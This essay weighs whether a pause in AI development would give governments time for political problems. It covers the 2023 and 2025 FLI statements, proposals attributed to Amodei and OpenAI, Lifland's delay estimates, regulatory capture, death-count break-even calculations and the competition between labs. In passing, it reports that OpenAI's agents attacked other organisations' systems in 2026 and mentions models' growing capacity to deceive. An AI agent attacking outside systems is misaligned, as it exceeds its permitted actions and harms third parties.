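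Suppose a pause in AI research left 10,000 engineers looking for work, and 1 per cent of them went into public policy. A foundation could hire the same 100 people without a pause for $20 million a year, at $200,000 each. Somebody would have to pay for the 100 posts even with a pause, because the pause wouldn't create them.

The money is even less likely to move. Investors buy shares in AI companies because they expect a profit, and if a pause made those shares unattractive, they would buy shares in other companies. A government could tax AI companies and spend the proceeds on schools, but it doesn't need a pause to do that, and it would probably collect more from companies that were still growing.

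A pause would also take political effort. Legislators would have to draft it, inspectors would have to check data centres, and diplomats would have to persuade other countries to join, while the companies lobbied to end it. At first, it might well draw a larger number of capable people away from other political problems than it freed to work on them.

### What the proposals ask for

The Future of Life Institute's March 2023 letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, did deal with politics. The institute asked whether people should let machines spread propaganda and automate away all the jobs, and argued that "unelected tech leaders" should not make such decisions. It wanted new regulators, legal liability for harm caused by AI, and well-funded institutions to cope with economic and political disruption, "especially to democracy".

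*FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that AI research in general would continue during the pause and people could keep using existing products. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) admitted that the political measures would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months" but hoped a pause would build support for them.

The first reference in the letter was a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, known as "Stochastic Parrots", by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and others. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes their reply, in which they agreed with some of the recommendations, such as marking synthetic media so that people can recognise it, but complained that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) blamed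 the harms of automated systems on the people and corporations that deploy them, and asked regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

Regulators can do all of that while development continues. A government can make a company disclose the data used to train its last model, or pay data labellers properly, without stopping it from training the next one. A halt could still make regulators' work easier, since they would have fewer new products to understand. But no leading laboratory stopped for the six months. As that period ended, the institute published *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), in which signatories discussed what should happen next.

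The institute's 2025 statement on superintelligence went further by calling for a ban with no time limit, but the ban would cover only the development of superintelligence, not less powerful AI. It would stay until there was "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that people could build superintelligence safely and controllably. More than 134,000 people have signed the statement.

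*Pacing the Frontier*, the statement that employees of leading AI companies published in July 2026, is milder. It asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing down automated AI development. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives were among the signatories. As Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signatories wanted the ability to slow down later and did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

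In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development because AI was speeding up the development of its successors and OpenAI's agents had attacked other organisations' systems that summer. He still wanted companies to train new models, but slowly enough that they could make each one safe and outside evaluators could check the work. He mainly wanted time for technical research, though he added that society needed time to deliberate about how to use AI.

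On 30 November Amodei proposed legislation. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) lists its main measures: mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators working inside the companies, government power to block training or releases, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help develop the next. On the same day Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. Companies could raise these limits only after proving their safeguards.

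None of these proposals is meant to solve political problems outside AI. The 2023 letter comes closest, but its passage on democracy is about disruption that AI would cause. A critic who wants a pause so that governments can deal with poverty or unfair electoral boundaries is therefore asking for something that none of these proposals includes.

The 2025 statement calls for superintelligence not to be built until it has public support. In 2023, Lazar and colleagues asked whether a democratic majority anywhere supported building such systems. The statement's signatures can't show whether one does, because people who sign a petition aren't a representative sample of voters. Even a majority that favoured slowing down might not accept the drawbacks of a halt or use the time for reform.

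### Which political problems need time

Extra time helps with a political problem if AI is making the problem more urgent and somebody can use the time to prepare.

| Problem | How a pause could help | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Laws on advanced AI | Legislators can act before the systems arrive | They may put the work off until the pause is nearly over |
| Job loss | Workers can retrain, and governments can set up income support | Employers can keep automating with existing models |
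| Concentration of power | Governments can write rules on competition and oversight | The current leaders may write the rules to suit themselves |
| Poverty, discrimination and unfair elections | Governments have one less crisis to manage | The people who oppose reform will still oppose it |

The argument for buying time is strongest where AI changes faster than institutions can. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei contrasts the slowness of politics with the progress of AI models, which he says have gone in four years from barely producing a line of working code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. If a legislature takes two years to pass a law, the law may regulate the wrong thing by the time it passes.

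Job loss shows why the speed of change matters. Suppose AI will eliminate a million jobs and a country's colleges can retrain 250,000 people a year. If the losses take two years, 500,000 people will still be waiting to retrain when the last jobs go, whereas if they take four years, the colleges can retrain everyone in that time. A year's pause before the losses begin would help much less, unless the government used it to expand the colleges, because few people retrain for a new career while they still have the old one.

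The measures now under discussion would gain less time than that. Eli Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which models how quickly AI might develop. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These are medians with wide uncertainty, and they assume the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. In the example above, four extra months would let the colleges retrain about 83,000 more people, which is worthwhile, but most of the problem would remain.

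Anthropic's voluntary measures would have a smaller effect. Lifland expects the company's experimental 14-day waiting period to delay the two milestones by about two and four weeks respectively if it lasts until both are reached. Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks, but its research continued in the meantime. In Lifland's model, this postponement delays the milestones by only two or three days, which is too short for a parliament to do much, though he thinks the figure is slightly too low.

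### Whether politics would use the time

According to VandeHei and Allen, there were no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, though the companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House. But eleven weeks is a short time for Congress to pass a law, and politicians had been active. In *Policy can still work on short timelines* (2026), Hashim, Irwin and Ford describe Californian proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies, and a new version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would set minimum national standards. They think the people in AI safety who have given up on legislation did so too soon.

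All of this evidence concerns AI. It suggests that politicians might use a pause to write AI law, but not that they would use it to reform housing or policing. Those reforms usually stall because powerful people oppose them or voters disagree, and both will still be true in a year. Legislators also did not end poverty in the many years before advanced AI existed.

A pause could even make politicians slower to act, because alarm about AI put the subject on their agenda in the autumn of 2026 and a halt might persuade them that the emergency was over. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that, after the break-in by his company's agents, Altman said developers might need to slow down to leave "enough time for society to harden". This reason avoids some of the difficulty because it doesn't depend only on legislators. Hospitals and banks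 can improve their computer security during a delay without waiting for Congress.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump who was previously in charge of AI policy at the White House, thinks Amodei's plan would mostly benefit companies like Amodei's. VandeHei and Allen quote him calling it "regulatory capture" and arguing that large laboratories can absorb its fixed costs, while the many small companies that customise models cannot. Lazar and colleagues made a similar complaint from the other side of politics in 2023, warning that the regulations AI leaders were asking for would further strengthen those leaders' power.

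Fixed costs do favour large companies. If a risk assessment costs $10 million, it takes 0.1 per cent of a $10 billion budget and 10 per cent of a $100 million one. The objection is weaker against Amodei's proposal, because he wants the rules to cover frontier models, the most capable ones. A small business that adapts an ordinary model to read invoices would presumably be exempt, but a start-up that hoped to overtake Anthropic would not be. The waiting period may even help companies that are behind, because it applies to models with significantly greater capabilities, which the leader will have first.

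Sacks had told the companies in September that they were free to slow down by themselves. He accused them of wanting antitrust law suspended "so you can form a cartel", and objected to any approval process that would replace their liability for faulty products (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Amodei answers the point about liability in his November essay, writing that companies that obey the new rules should still have to pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

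For people who worry about present harms, the larger danger may be that Congress agrees to regulate frontier models in return for stopping states from passing their own AI laws. Amodei opposes this in most areas. Mowshowitz also wants states to remain free to regulate frontier models, but thinks federal law could override them on content labelling, deepfakes and child safety. Critics of extinction talk want laws on those subjects. If Congress made such a deal and wrote weak federal rules on them, a measure to slow down AI would make present harms worse.

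### The cost of a year's delay

A pause also delays whatever good AI would do. About 60 million people die each year. If more capable AI would prevent 5 per cent of those deaths, a year's delay leads to 3 million more deaths. The delay prevents as many deaths in expectation as it causes if it lowers the probability of a catastrophe that kills all 8.2 billion people by about 0.037 percentage points (3 million ÷ 8.2 billion).

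The 5 per cent is the share of deaths that AI eventually prevents, even if reaching that level takes years. Suppose AI would prevent 1 per cent of deaths in its first year, 2 per cent in the next, and so on up to 5 per cent from the fifth year onwards. It would save 9 million lives in the first five years. If it started a year late, it would save only 6 million by the same date, and after that the number saved each year would be the same in both cases. The total loss is 3 million lives, or 5 per cent of one year's deaths.

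Political gains reduce the net cost. Let *D* be the number of deaths the delay causes, *G* the lives that better politics would save if governments used the time, and *q* the probability that they would use it. The cut in risk needed to break even is then

(*D* − *q* × *G*) ÷ 8.2 billion

If governments have a 20 per cent chance of using the year well enough to save a million lives, the expected gain is 200,000 lives. This lowers the break-even cut only slightly, from 0.037 to 0.034 points.

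| Share of deaths AI would prevent | Delay | Political gain if governments use the time | Chance that they use it | Break-even cut in risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 year | None | – | 0.007 |
| 5% | 1 year | None | – | 0.037 |
| 5% | 1 year | 1 million lives | 20% | 0.034 |
| 5% | 1 year | 10 million lives | 20% | 0.012 |
| 5% | 1 year | 10 million lives | 5% | 0.030 |
| 20% | 1 year | 10 million lives | 20% | 0.12 |
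| 5% | 10 years | None | – | 0.37 |
| 50% | 10 years | None | – | 3.7 |

Nobody has measured how much a year's delay would lower the risk. If the estimated probability of catastrophe is 1 per cent and a year of extra safety work would remove a tenth of it, the risk falls by 0.1 percentage points, nearly three times the reduction needed to offset the lives lost to the delay on the 5 per cent assumption. If the estimate is 0.1 per cent, the same proportional cut is only 0.01 points, and the delay would lose more lives than it saved.

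These figures make a pause hard to justify for a critic who considers the risk of extinction negligible, because that critic can count only the political gains. If there is a 20 per cent chance that governments use the time, they would have to be able to save 15 million lives by using it, a quarter of all the people who die in a year. The best argument for a pause is the risk of extinction, which the critics call speculative.

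But many of the same critics think AI companies exaggerate the benefits as well as the dangers. If more capable AI would prevent only 0.1 per cent of deaths, a year's delay would mean 60,000 more deaths, and governments with the same 20 per cent chance of success would need to save only 300,000 lives to make up for them. A critic who is sceptical about both the benefits and the dangers can therefore support a pause without contradicting herself, but not if she accepts the companies' promises about medicine, dismisses their warnings and still expects the political gains to outweigh the lives lost.

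### What a count of deaths leaves out

The calculation treats all deaths alike. A new drug for heart failure might give an elderly patient ten more years, while a catastrophe would take perhaps 40 from the average person. Counted in years of life, the year's delay would lose 30 million and a catastrophe 328 billion, so the break-even cut falls from 0.037 to 0.009 points. If AI could stop people from ageing, each death it prevented would save far more years, but a catastrophe would also take those extra years from everyone, so the figure would move back up towards 0.037.

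Most of the political gains from a pause are things other than lives saved. A worker who retrains in time keeps a home and an income, and a country that prevents one company or ruler from controlling the most powerful AI may keep its freedom. Someone who values these things could reasonably accept a pause even if it caused more deaths than it prevented. But a pause would also delay benefits of AI beyond medicine, such as whatever it does for incomes in poor countries, where a small rise matters a great deal.

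The count also doesn't show how a delay would affect different people. People who are already seriously ill would lose most, because the treatments may come too late for them. Young people have more years in which to benefit from a safer transition. Adding up the totals doesn't settle what a government owes each group.

### Bostrom and Barnett on delay

Nick Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste* that safety should take priority over speed. According to Barnett's summary in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026), Bostrom estimated that a future of space settlement could support far more than 10^23 lives. Faster progress might save a few billion at best, so even a minute cut in the risk of extinction is worth more. On that estimate, a year's delay that causes 3 million deaths breaks even if it cuts the risk by three parts in 10^17. By this reasoning, almost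 any delay would be justified, even one lasting centuries.

Barnett replies that Bostrom's argument applies better to asteroids than to AI. An asteroid would leave nobody to settle space, whereas AI systems that destroyed humanity might settle it themselves. Barnett thinks human extinction by AI would be a disaster for the 8 billion people alive but not the loss of the whole future. Only people who think an AI civilisation could be worth roughly as much as a human one will find this persuasive. The reply doesn't affect the calculation above, which counts only people alive today.

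Barnett accepts that a year's delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but rejects a ten-year delay that cut it by one point, because nearly a billion people would die whom AI might have saved. That figure is too high, since 60 million people die each year from all causes, or 600 million in a decade. A one-point cut in risk saves 82 million lives in expectation, so a ten-year delay would lose more lives than it saved only if AI would have prevented more than about 14 per cent of deaths in that decade. If AI would have prevented 5 per cent, the delay would lose 30 million lives, fewer than it saved, and Barnett should support it.

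Barnett also argues that people can't reliably predict the long-term effects of a policy, and should therefore judge AI by what it does for people in the next few decades. He notes that experts disagree about the effects of housing policy over 20 years, despite plenty of data. This is a fair objection to calculations involving 10^23 people, but a catastrophe that might happen within ten years is a short-term effect too. His own prediction that AI will bring rapid medical progress is hardly more certain than the political benefits of a pause, and has no better track record.

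One commenter on his post, Charlie Guthmann, adds that some long-term effects are easier to predict than others. An observer five million years ago could not have foreseen human history in any detail, but might have guessed that humans would be bad for chimpanzees.

### Rivals who carry on

If one company slows down, its competitors may overtake it. Axios describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer to slow down together. Suppose two companies each gain 3 if both slow down and 2 if both race, while a company that races alone gains 4 and leaves the other with 1. Each company gains 1 more by racing than by slowing down in either case, so both race and end up with 2 instead of 3.

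Sacks's advice that the companies just slow down doesn't solve this unless they can make an agreement and check that the others are keeping it. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* makes the same point about countries, and it explains why the employees asked for tools in July. Companies sometimes act alone, as Anthropic has with its 14-day wait, but such steps are small.

In 2023, the Future of Life Institute argued that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. This is hard to reconcile with its admission that the political measures would take longer than six months. A country that pauses alone can safely do so only while its lead lasts, and political reform usually takes longer.

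Amodei and Lifland draw opposite conclusions from this. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China. He therefore wants America to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate a joint slowdown. If China insisted on racing, he would have America resume as slowly as it could without losing.

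Some political problems depend more than others on what rival countries do. A ban on training larger models in America would not protect an American translator if her clients could use a better Chinese model. The ban could still give Congress time to decide what American companies owe to the workers they replace.

### Help from AI with politics

Amodei hopes that AI will cure most major diseases within five to ten years, make the world much richer and bring a "renaissance of democracy and freedom". If he is right, pausing AI research to make time for political problems could delay their solutions.

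Under most proposed pauses, people could keep using existing models. Politicians would lose only the extra help that better models would have given. That help might be considerable in designing a vaccine, but it would be small in a dispute over where to build houses, because neighbours would still object even if politicians had better advice. Some other political uses of AI, such as faking a candidate's speech, do more harm as models improve.

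Guy Raveh, another commenter on Barnett's post, suggests speeding up useful scientific tools such as AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, while slowing down large language models. Barnett doubts that this would give people most of the benefits of AI. He argues that more spending on medical research in 1925 would not have produced MRI scanners, because they needed other industries, including one that could make large amounts of liquid helium. He expects the greatest gains to come from systems that can do many kinds of work, and thinks the same abilities make those systems dangerous. If he is right, a selective pause would still delay many of the benefits, though people would get some from tools such as AlphaFold.

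### Safety work that needs advanced models

Amodei thinks the pause people asked for in 2023 made little sense because safety researchers had nothing useful to study. The models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so working on their alignment would have revealed little about how to align more capable models. He calls current models an "almost endless gold mine" of insight and believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

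This is a reason to pause now rather than in 2023, but it counts against a very long pause. Researchers would eventually learn most of what they can from today's models, and the next generation may fail in new ways. A halt that banned every experiment on advanced models would be even worse, because it would stop the safety work immediately.

Barnett objects more broadly. Aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely, saw what went wrong and fixed it, and he expects a halt mostly to interrupt that process. But a halt in training would leave existing models in use, so people would keep discovering their faults. The commenter titotal agrees that societies learn by using a technology, but points out that they find it harder to adapt when the technology changes very fast. For example, if a new model arrives every three months and a hospital takes a year to learn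 what is wrong with one, the hospital is always several models behind.

### Full halts, slower progress and exit conditions

Suppose two more years of progress at the current speed would produce AI that could do most office work. A two-year halt followed by progress at the current speed would delay this until the end of the fourth year, and so would progress at half speed from the start. Office workers would get the same amount of warning under either policy, but the halt would keep AI at its present level for the first two years, whereas at half speed it would improve throughout.

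Two years of research at half speed would produce models a year better than today's, along with their benefits and dangers, while a two-year halt would produce none. The halt is better for a legislature that wants to pass a law before anything changes. Colleges and courts may do better with the slower pace, because they learn what people need from the cases that come in. Safety researchers working at half speed would also have twice as long as usual to study each new model. If companies keep buying computer chips during a halt, they can move unusually fast when it ends, which shortens the delay. Lifland prefers a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research.

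A pause also needs a rule for when it ends. A fixed date lets everyone plan, but politicians may waste the time. If the pause ends only when politicians finish a task, its length depends on them. Suppose it lasts until a legislature passes a particular law, which has a 50 per cent chance of happening each year. The pause will last two years on average and, on the 5 per cent assumption, lead to 6 million additional deaths. If the chance is only 10 per cent each year, it will last ten years on average and lead to 30 million. A two-year limit would reduce the average lengths to 1.5 and 1.9 years.

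"Until politics is fixed" is a much worse condition for ending a pause than either of these. No country has fixed its politics, and voters disagree about what that would mean. A party that liked the pause would also have a reason to block political reform, because doing so could prolong the pause. The 2025 statement has a milder form of the same problem, since it doesn't specify who decides when there is broad enough scientific consensus or enough public support.

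A critic who wants a pause for political reasons would do better to tie its end to something officials can check, such as a working income support scheme for people who lose their jobs to AI, or a regulator with enough staff to inspect the largest companies. AI companies would then have a reason to lobby for the scheme, because they could not train larger models until it existed. Also setting a final date would weaken that incentive, since the companies could wait, but without one, the companies' opponents could prolong the pause by voting against income support.
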